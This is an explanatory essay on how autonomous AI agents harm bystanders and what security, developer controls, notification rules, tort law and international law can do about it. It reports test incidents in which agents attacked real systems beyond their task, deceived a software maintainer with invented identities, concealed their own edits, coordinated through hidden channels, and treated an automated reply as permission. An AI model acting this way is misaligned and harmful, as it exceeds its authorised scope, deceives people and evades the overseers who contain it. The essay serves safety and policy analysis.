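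A misconfigured test makes an agent's behaviour harder to interpret, because an agent told to attack a practice network may mistake a real company for part of the exercise. In that case, it has misidentified its target. One Anthropic model stopped when it recognised that its target was real, which is the best evidence in this record that an agent can distinguish a bystander from a target and act accordingly. But this protects bystanders only if the agent recognises them, much as the protection of outsiders from Stuxnet depended on the worm correctly identifying the machinery it was meant to attack.

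In its *Incident Report* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes 122 runs in which agents had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against misuse. On 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

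| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project, which is software that anyone can use and propose changes to. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a real maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look innocent. The maintainer rejected the change. Another agent left messages inviting others to cooperate, and later agents found and used its abandoned accounts.

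AISI's investigation found no resulting harm, and 112 of the 122 runs stayed within bounds. But AISI says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being alert. A bystander can fall under two premises of the argument at once, as the maintainer did. His approval was useful to the agent's plan, and he became an obstacle when he withheld it.

The test was again partly to blame. In some runs, a faulty prompt led agents to believe they couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond it. Nobody had told them not to deceive people online. AISI also can't be sure when the agents understood that their actions were real. But some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended, so impossible tasks can't be the whole explanation.

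The software developer Simon Willison thought it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no filters had attacked real targets. He was more surprised that AISI had given them that access. These conditions made the attacks possible, but they applied to all 122 runs, and most agents did not attack real targets. The five other models may have been better behaved, or they may not have been capable enough to think of attacking. The second possibility is worse for bystanders, because the problem would then grow as models become more capable.

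Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes findings that AISI and a second tester announced on the same day, and reports that some attempts to hack outside systems had succeeded. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies. Those incidents didn't necessarily all harm bystanders, because an agent can cheat on a task without touching anyone else's property.

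### A simulated internet

Researchers can study this behaviour without endangering anyone by giving agents a fake internet. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra this way before OpenAI released it, again with the filters against hacking switched off. AISI counted how often each model completed a supply-chain attack on software outside the scope of its task. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people rely on in order to reach them through it.

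| Model | Runs with a completed supply-chain attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

Astra used fake identities to deceive developers and fake accounts to dispute correct security reviews. Help Net Security reports that AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack on the simulated internet, so unclear instructions don't fully explain its behaviour.

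Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had reasoned that a person probably hadn't written the reply. Asking is a good sign, since an attentive operator could have refused, but the people whose software it was about to attack had no say.

The rise from 0 to 29.2 per cent measures skill as well as willingness, since a model needs both to complete an attack and Astra is the more capable hacker. Astra may also have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation, which AISI considers the main limitation of the results. An agent that suspects a simulation might attack more freely because it thinks nobody real will suffer, or behave better because it thinks somebody is watching.

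OpenAI reports nearly the opposite trend, saying Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from the company's own use of Codex, its programming tool, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour.

Both findings could be true. Ordinary programming tasks rarely give an agent a reason to attack anyone, while a difficult hacking challenge gives it a reason and the tools. A model could become more reliable at everyday work and also more likely to succeed at something harmful when it goes wrong. The average over thousands of ordinary tasks may be more useful to the customer using the agent, but a bystander has more reason to worry about the rare bad run because she gets no benefit from the good ones.

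### Governments as bystanders

In late September 2026, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Help Net Security reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. Australia had not built the agent and was not its enemy, so the case shows that agents can affect uninvolved states as well as companies such as Hugging Face. Unauthorised access to files is far less serious than shutting down a health service, and it does not by itself show that the agent was trying to get anything from Australia beyond information.

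Better defences should help, but recent models have become good at getting past them. In December, AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had hardened and built with no deliberate way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168.

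The agents attacked the network they had been told to attack, so this test of their ability isn't evidence about whether they would leave outsiders alone. It was also easier than a real attack in some ways. The network had automated protection but no security staff to respond, and a configuration error gave the agents a better starting position than AISI had intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. Still, an AI that is indifferent to a company has less reason to leave it alone if breaking in costs $168 and takes a day than if it takes a team of experts several months.

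Not every attack that involves AI belongs in this record. Shortly before the Zero Energy results came out, an attack disabled online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions for days. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* calls it an AI-powered hack and mentions speculation that rogue AI might be behind recent such attacks. But according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, the government had not yet said who was responsible. If people directed the attack, they used AI as a weapon, and the millions of claimants who couldn't reach their benefits were bystanders to a human plan rather than a rogue AI's.

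## What protects people who are neither makers nor targets

Bystanders are often less able to protect themselves from an AI than its enemies are. People who have made an enemy usually know it, so they can prepare for an attack, negotiate, or give up whatever the AI objects to. A bystander usually gets no warning and has no dispute to settle. Australia, for example, had no dispute with the OpenAI agent that broke into its Medicare statistics portal. Bystanders also never agreed to the risk. A developer's shareholders accept it in exchange for profit and customers in exchange for a useful product, but an outsider may get nothing in return.

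Staying neutral isn't enough to protect bystanders. Neutrality protects a country in a human war if the warring states would lose something by attacking it, such as its trade, or might drive it to join the other side. But Germany invaded neutral Belgium in 1914 because the route it wanted into France ran through Belgium. An indifferent AI would likewise respect a country's neutrality only while violating it was more trouble than it was worth.

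Some bystanders can protect themselves better than others. A company connected to the internet is easy for an agent to reach, but it can improve its security, keep records of what happened and sue. A member of the public has fewer options. A patient can't fix a weakness in a hospital's computers, and if an attack delays her treatment, she may never learn why. A state that builds no frontier AI (the most capable current models) can pass laws and defend its own systems, but it can't inspect a laboratory in another country or order that laboratory to stop a test.

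| Protection | Who has to provide it | Against present agents | After a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | The bystander | Stops some attacks and limits others | Fails if the AI wants what is inside |
| Limits and monitoring | The developer | Can stop an attack before it reaches anyone | Has already failed |
| Prompt notification | The developer | Limits the damage and saves evidence | Nobody could act on it |
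| Compensation | Courts and insurers | Covers some losses and encourages care | No court could order it |
| International duties | The developer's government | Weak, but can lead to better rules | No government could enforce them |

Nearly all of these protections fail after a takeover because they rely on people who can still switch off a machine, order a payment or punish a broken promise. Anything developers had already built into the AI's goals might survive, such as some concern for outsiders or a penalty for side effects. The other protections help only if they make a takeover less likely.

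### What outsiders can do for themselves

Two of the outsiders that agents used in July 2026 had left a program open to anyone or a password in public view, so ordinary security would have helped. The Legal 500's *Responding To AI-Driven Cyber Incidents* (2026) advises companies to remove unnecessary access rights, preserve evidence and rehearse how they would contain an attack. However, participants at an American government workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

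Good security may protect bystanders better than targets. An agent that needs a computer may not need any particular one, so it may move on to an easier victim, whereas an agent with a target can't switch. But this moves the harm to another bystander, and it helps only while the agent needs few computers and doesn't think the well-defended company has something special, as the agents in July thought Hugging Face did.

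Much of the official advice is for organisations that use AI agents. In May 2026, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and other agencies from the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand released guidance on adopting agents (CISA, 2026). Someone else's agent can still attack a company that follows such guidance perfectly or uses no agents at all.

### Limits at the source

A developer that contains its AI agents protects all outsiders, including people who have never heard of it. On 16 October 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for containing agents. The practices apply mainly to organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little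 supervision.

The agencies define a control incident as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an operator has set on their task or the measures that keep humans in charge. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. Such an incident is close to a small-scale case of an AI going rogue. Besides hacking, it could include moving physical machinery, contacting outsiders or making payments without permission. A near miss falls short of an incident but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

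Several of the practices would have helped in July. The agencies advise developers to give agents only the access they need, to let them reach only approved addresses, and to discard each computing environment after one use. They also advise restricting messages between agents to intended channels, which would have ruled out the message boards that OpenAI's agents set up in its package store. Developers should expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently.

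National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes the later practices. Developers should plant decoys that raise an alarm when an agent strays, and have people and models from a different family check important facts. Before restarting, they should confirm that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. This precaution addresses a real failure, since OpenAI's agents found a new way to exchange messages the day after testing resumed in July. Training a model after an incident could also teach it to hide bad behaviour, and the agencies advise designing the recovery to avoid that.

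These measures are among the best protections against present agents because they work even if the agents don't care about outsiders at all. The agencies also recommend clear instructions, but these are less reliable. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally attacked simulated outsiders after AISI had told it exactly what was in scope. The main weakness is that the practices are voluntary. A developer that follows them has slower tests and needs extra staff, while much of the benefit goes to strangers.

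The definition also excludes an agent that an attacker has tricked with hidden instructions. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive at the security company Mitiga, criticises this as a blind spot. The distinction makes little difference to the company that lost its data, though it is reasonable for investigators, who need to know whether to look for a human attacker.

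### Telling the people affected

OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach 84 days after it happened, according to TechRadar, which also reports two other long delays. An outside organization that doesn't know about a break-in may not replace stolen passwords or look for anything the agent left behind. It may also lose the evidence, because companies typically delete their security logs after 90 days.

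| Incident | Delay | Time left before 90-day logs disappear |
|---|---|---|
| A Claude model sent a false tip to Philadelphia police | 72 days before anyone detected it | 18 days |
| An OpenAI agent broke into Medicare's portal | 84 days before OpenAI told Australia | 6 days |
| Google's Gemini broke into three companies | About four months before Google confirmed it | None |

The three delays measure somewhat different things, and an executive at a security company has a commercial reason to emphasise them. They are still worrying, because an organisation that learned of a breach on day 84 would have less than a week to save records from day 1.

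Under the October practices, developers should notify everyone whose systems their agents compromised or exploited, including third parties that were not the final target. This would cover the Modal customer whose rented computer the agents took over on their way to Hugging Face. Developers should also share timelines and transcripts with the people responding to the breach, and give outsiders a way to report trouble, because the victim may notice first, as Hugging Face did.

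Existing legal duties fit these cases badly. Mondaq's *What CIRCIA Means For The Nation's Critical Infrastructure* explains a 2022 American law that could apply to about 316,000 organisations, such as hospitals and water companies. An organisation that suffers a serious attack will have to report it to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred. The final rule was still pending when the article came out. The duty falls on the victim, who can't report an attack it doesn't know about, while the developer whose agent carried out the attack could learn of it months before the victim does.

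California has required large AI developers to report certain safety incidents since January 2026, usually within 15 days. But the reports go to the state's emergency office, and a loss of control generally counts only if it causes death or injury, so an agent that quietly copies a foreign government's files could fall outside the law.

Contracts can provide some protection. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 called for stronger contract terms on incident notification. A company that buys an agent can negotiate such terms, but a bystander has no contract and so needs a general rule, such as a legal duty on developers to notify any identifiable outsider within a fixed number of days.

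### Paying for the harm

A bystander has no contract with the developer, so she has to claim compensation under tort law, which covers wrongs between people who may never have dealt with each other. The usual claim is negligence, for which she must show that the developer owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused her loss.

American courts sometimes judge reasonable care with a test that the judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Let B be what a precaution costs, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of that harm. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

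B < PL

Suppose a developer could spend $1 million on better isolation and so remove a 2 per cent chance of $100 million in damage. The precaution would prevent $2 million in expected harm, so leaving it out is negligent. If it cost $3 million, the developer could leave it out without being negligent, and a bystander who suffered the damage would have to bear the loss herself.

Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm even if it took reasonable care. In the English case *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a mill owner's new reservoir burst through old mine shafts and flooded a neighbour's mine. The courts held the mill owner liable although he had not been negligent himself. The neighbour was a bystander in the sense used here, since he had no part in building the reservoir and nobody meant to flood him.

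The choice between negligence and strict liability affects whether a developer runs a risky test at all. Suppose a test is worth $4 million to a developer and, even with every reasonable precaution, has a 2 per cent chance of doing $300 million of damage to outsiders. The expected damage is $6 million. Under negligence, a careful developer owes nothing and runs the test. Under strict liability, it expects to pay more than it gains, so it has a reason to cancel the test or find a safer design. Strict liability also means the bystander doesn't have to prove which precaution was missing. That could be hard when most of the evidence is in the developer's logs.

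Under strict liability, a developer might have to pay for damage that the victim could have prevented by requiring a password, although courts can reduce an award when the victim was careless. Strict liability could also discourage worthwhile AI research, because developers would pay for all the harm it causes but wouldn't be paid by everyone it benefits. But bystanders usually have little control over the risk, so their claim to strict liability is stronger than that of customers who chose the product.

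American courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law often guide judges, limits the category to uncommon activities that create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Testing a powerful agent might qualify if the agent could shut down a power station. Copying source code is not physical harm, so Hugging Face would probably have to claim on some other basis.

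The European Union's revised product liability rules, which its member states had to adopt by December 2026, cover software and don't require proof of fault. However, only individuals can claim under them, and a manufacturer can defend itself by showing that it never put the product on the market or into service. That defense could leave bystanders unprotected if a model escapes during testing before release.

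### Weil's proposal

Neither kind of liability deals well with a catastrophe. No court can compensate the dead, and trillions of dollars in damages would bankrupt any developer long before it had paid in full. A developer that cares only about money therefore has no more reason to avoid causing damage worth a thousand times its assets than damage that would just use them up.

In 2024, the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposed making developers pay for this risk earlier. He calls a risk uninsurable if the harm would be too large for anyone to collect damages afterwards. When an AI causes a smaller accident that could easily have been an uninsurable one, the court would add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk. In simplified form, if q is the chance that an activity causes a catastrophe, L the loss from the catastrophe and p the chance of a smaller accident that reaches court,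 the extra damages would be

D = qL / p

Suppose a test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 million accident and a 1 in 10 million chance of causing a catastrophe with $10 trillion in damage. Under ordinary strict liability, the developer's expected bill is $10,000. The catastrophe adds $1 million in expected harm, but nobody could collect damages for it. Under Weil's proposal, the developer would owe an extra $1 billion if the smaller accident happened. Its expected bill would rise to $1.01 million, giving it a reason to spend up to a hundred times as much on safety.

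The proposal answers the objection that no court can compensate people after a catastrophe, because developers would pay after a smaller accident, while courts still work. But the money would go mainly to whoever suffered that accident. The proposal protects everyone else only by making developers more careful, and they would receive nothing if that failed.

It also depends on smaller accidents happening first. If an AI behaved well until it was strong enough to take over, there would be no earlier case to bring. Judges and juries would also have to estimate q. If they accepted an estimate of 1 in 10 billion from the developer's expert, the extra damages in the example would fall from $1 billion to $1 million. In a case like Hugging Face's, OpenAI could cite METR's evidence that the agents showed little interest in keeping what they had seized to argue that the agents had posed hardly any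 risk of catastrophe.

American law presents further obstacles. Courts normally award punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court suggested in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. The award in the example is a hundred times the ordinary damages. Weil also favours compulsory insurance, which would depend less on a warning accident because an insurer could demand precautions before covering a test.

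### What current law leaves open

Mondaq's August 2026 legal commentary on the Hugging Face attack raises the problem of dividing responsibility among the company that developed a model, the one that tested it, the one that hosted it and any third party that left its systems exposed. It also treats foreseeability as important. OpenAI could say that nobody would have predicted the exact route its agents took to Hugging Face, but a court might reply that OpenAI only had to foresee a break-in of that general kind.

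Several other questions remain unsettled:

- Does an agent's own decision to leave its task break the chain of cause and effect between the developer's mistake and the harm?
- Can a company recover lost business and the cost of an investigation, given that negligence law often excludes purely financial losses?
- Can anyone commit a computer crime that requires intent if the developer didn't intend the break-in and the law doesn't treat the agent as a person?
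- Which country's courts should hear the claim when the developer, the servers and the victim are in three different places?

Developers will find it harder to call such attacks unforeseeable after the summer of 2026. National Law Review expects courts and others to use the October practices as a benchmark for reasonable conduct, although the practices are voluntary. This would help bystanders, since they could point to a published precaution that a developer had ignored. It would help less against a developer that followed all ten practices and still lost control of an agent.

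### Duties between states

A lawsuit against a developer does not deal with the government that allowed the dangerous activity, but international law had a rule for such governments long before AI. Fumes from a smelter at Trail, in Canada, damaged land across the border in Washington State. In 1941, an arbitration tribunal held that no state may let its territory be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. In 1949, the International Court of Justice stated more generally that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used to violate other states' rights.

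A state's duty to prevent cross-border harm is one of due diligence, a standard that resembles negligence. A state breaches it by failing to take reasonable steps against a serious risk it knew or should have known about, not merely because harm crosses its border. In 2001, the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, drafted articles applying this standard to hazardous activities. Under these, a state should require permission for such activities, assess the risk, and notify and consult other states likely to be affected.

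For AI, this would mean that a government with a frontier developer on its territory should license the most dangerous tests and warn other countries about them. But the 2001 articles cover only harm through physical consequences, so they would cover a flood caused by an agent that opened a dam, but probably not stolen files. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of international law and cyber operations, extends due diligence to operations that seriously harm another state, though some governments dispute that the duty is binding in this area. Reading non-public files on a Medicare portal may not be serious enough, and Australia would also have to show that the American government knew or should have known about the danger.

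Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states must regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction, though they accept that scientists disagree about how likely this is. They rely on the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law. Under this principle, uncertainty is no excuse for delaying action against serious and possibly irreversible harm. They combine it with the right to life in human rights law, which can require a government to protect people as well as refrain from killing them.

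This argument is ambitious, and its legal basis is uncertain. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the exact content of the precautionary principle. Governments also disagree about how far their human rights duties extend to people abroad. The United Nations Human Rights Committee says states should protect the lives of people outside their territory from activities that affect them directly and foreseeably, but the United States has long rejected such a broad reading. The argument is also about extinction, so it is less useful to a country mainly worried that an agent will disable its hospitals.

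Enforcement is harder still, because the International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, and China has none in force, so a country harmed by an American or Chinese developer would usually need the developer's government to consent to the case. The Trail smelter dispute reached a tribunal because both governments agreed to arbitrate. A small country could impose sanctions instead, but might do itself more harm by losing access to AI services.

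States can clarify such duties by agreeing on them in advance. A 1972 treaty makes a state strictly liable for damage its space objects cause on the ground. When the nuclear-powered Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million under the treaty and other international law. The Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million without accepting liability. Under a similar treaty for AI, victims wouldn't have to prove negligence, but the treaty couldn't force a powerful state to pay.

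An agreement on notification may be easier to reach. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation before the Soviet Union had told anyone abroad. Within five months, governments adopted a convention that requires states to promptly notify others of nuclear accidents that could affect them. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* proposes a standard record of AI incidents and near misses that countries could share even if their AI laws differ. Each record would include the agent's task, which limit it crossed, how people stopped it and what happened to outsiders. States that build no frontier AI could use this information to protect themselves without having to win a case.

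Bystanders can also prepare for failures that nobody warns them about. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) argues for emergency plans for an AI that escapes human oversight and disrupts essential services. A town whose engineers can work its pumps by hand could keep its water running if an agent disabled the control system. Manual control would be little help if a much stronger AI tried to take the reservoir itself.
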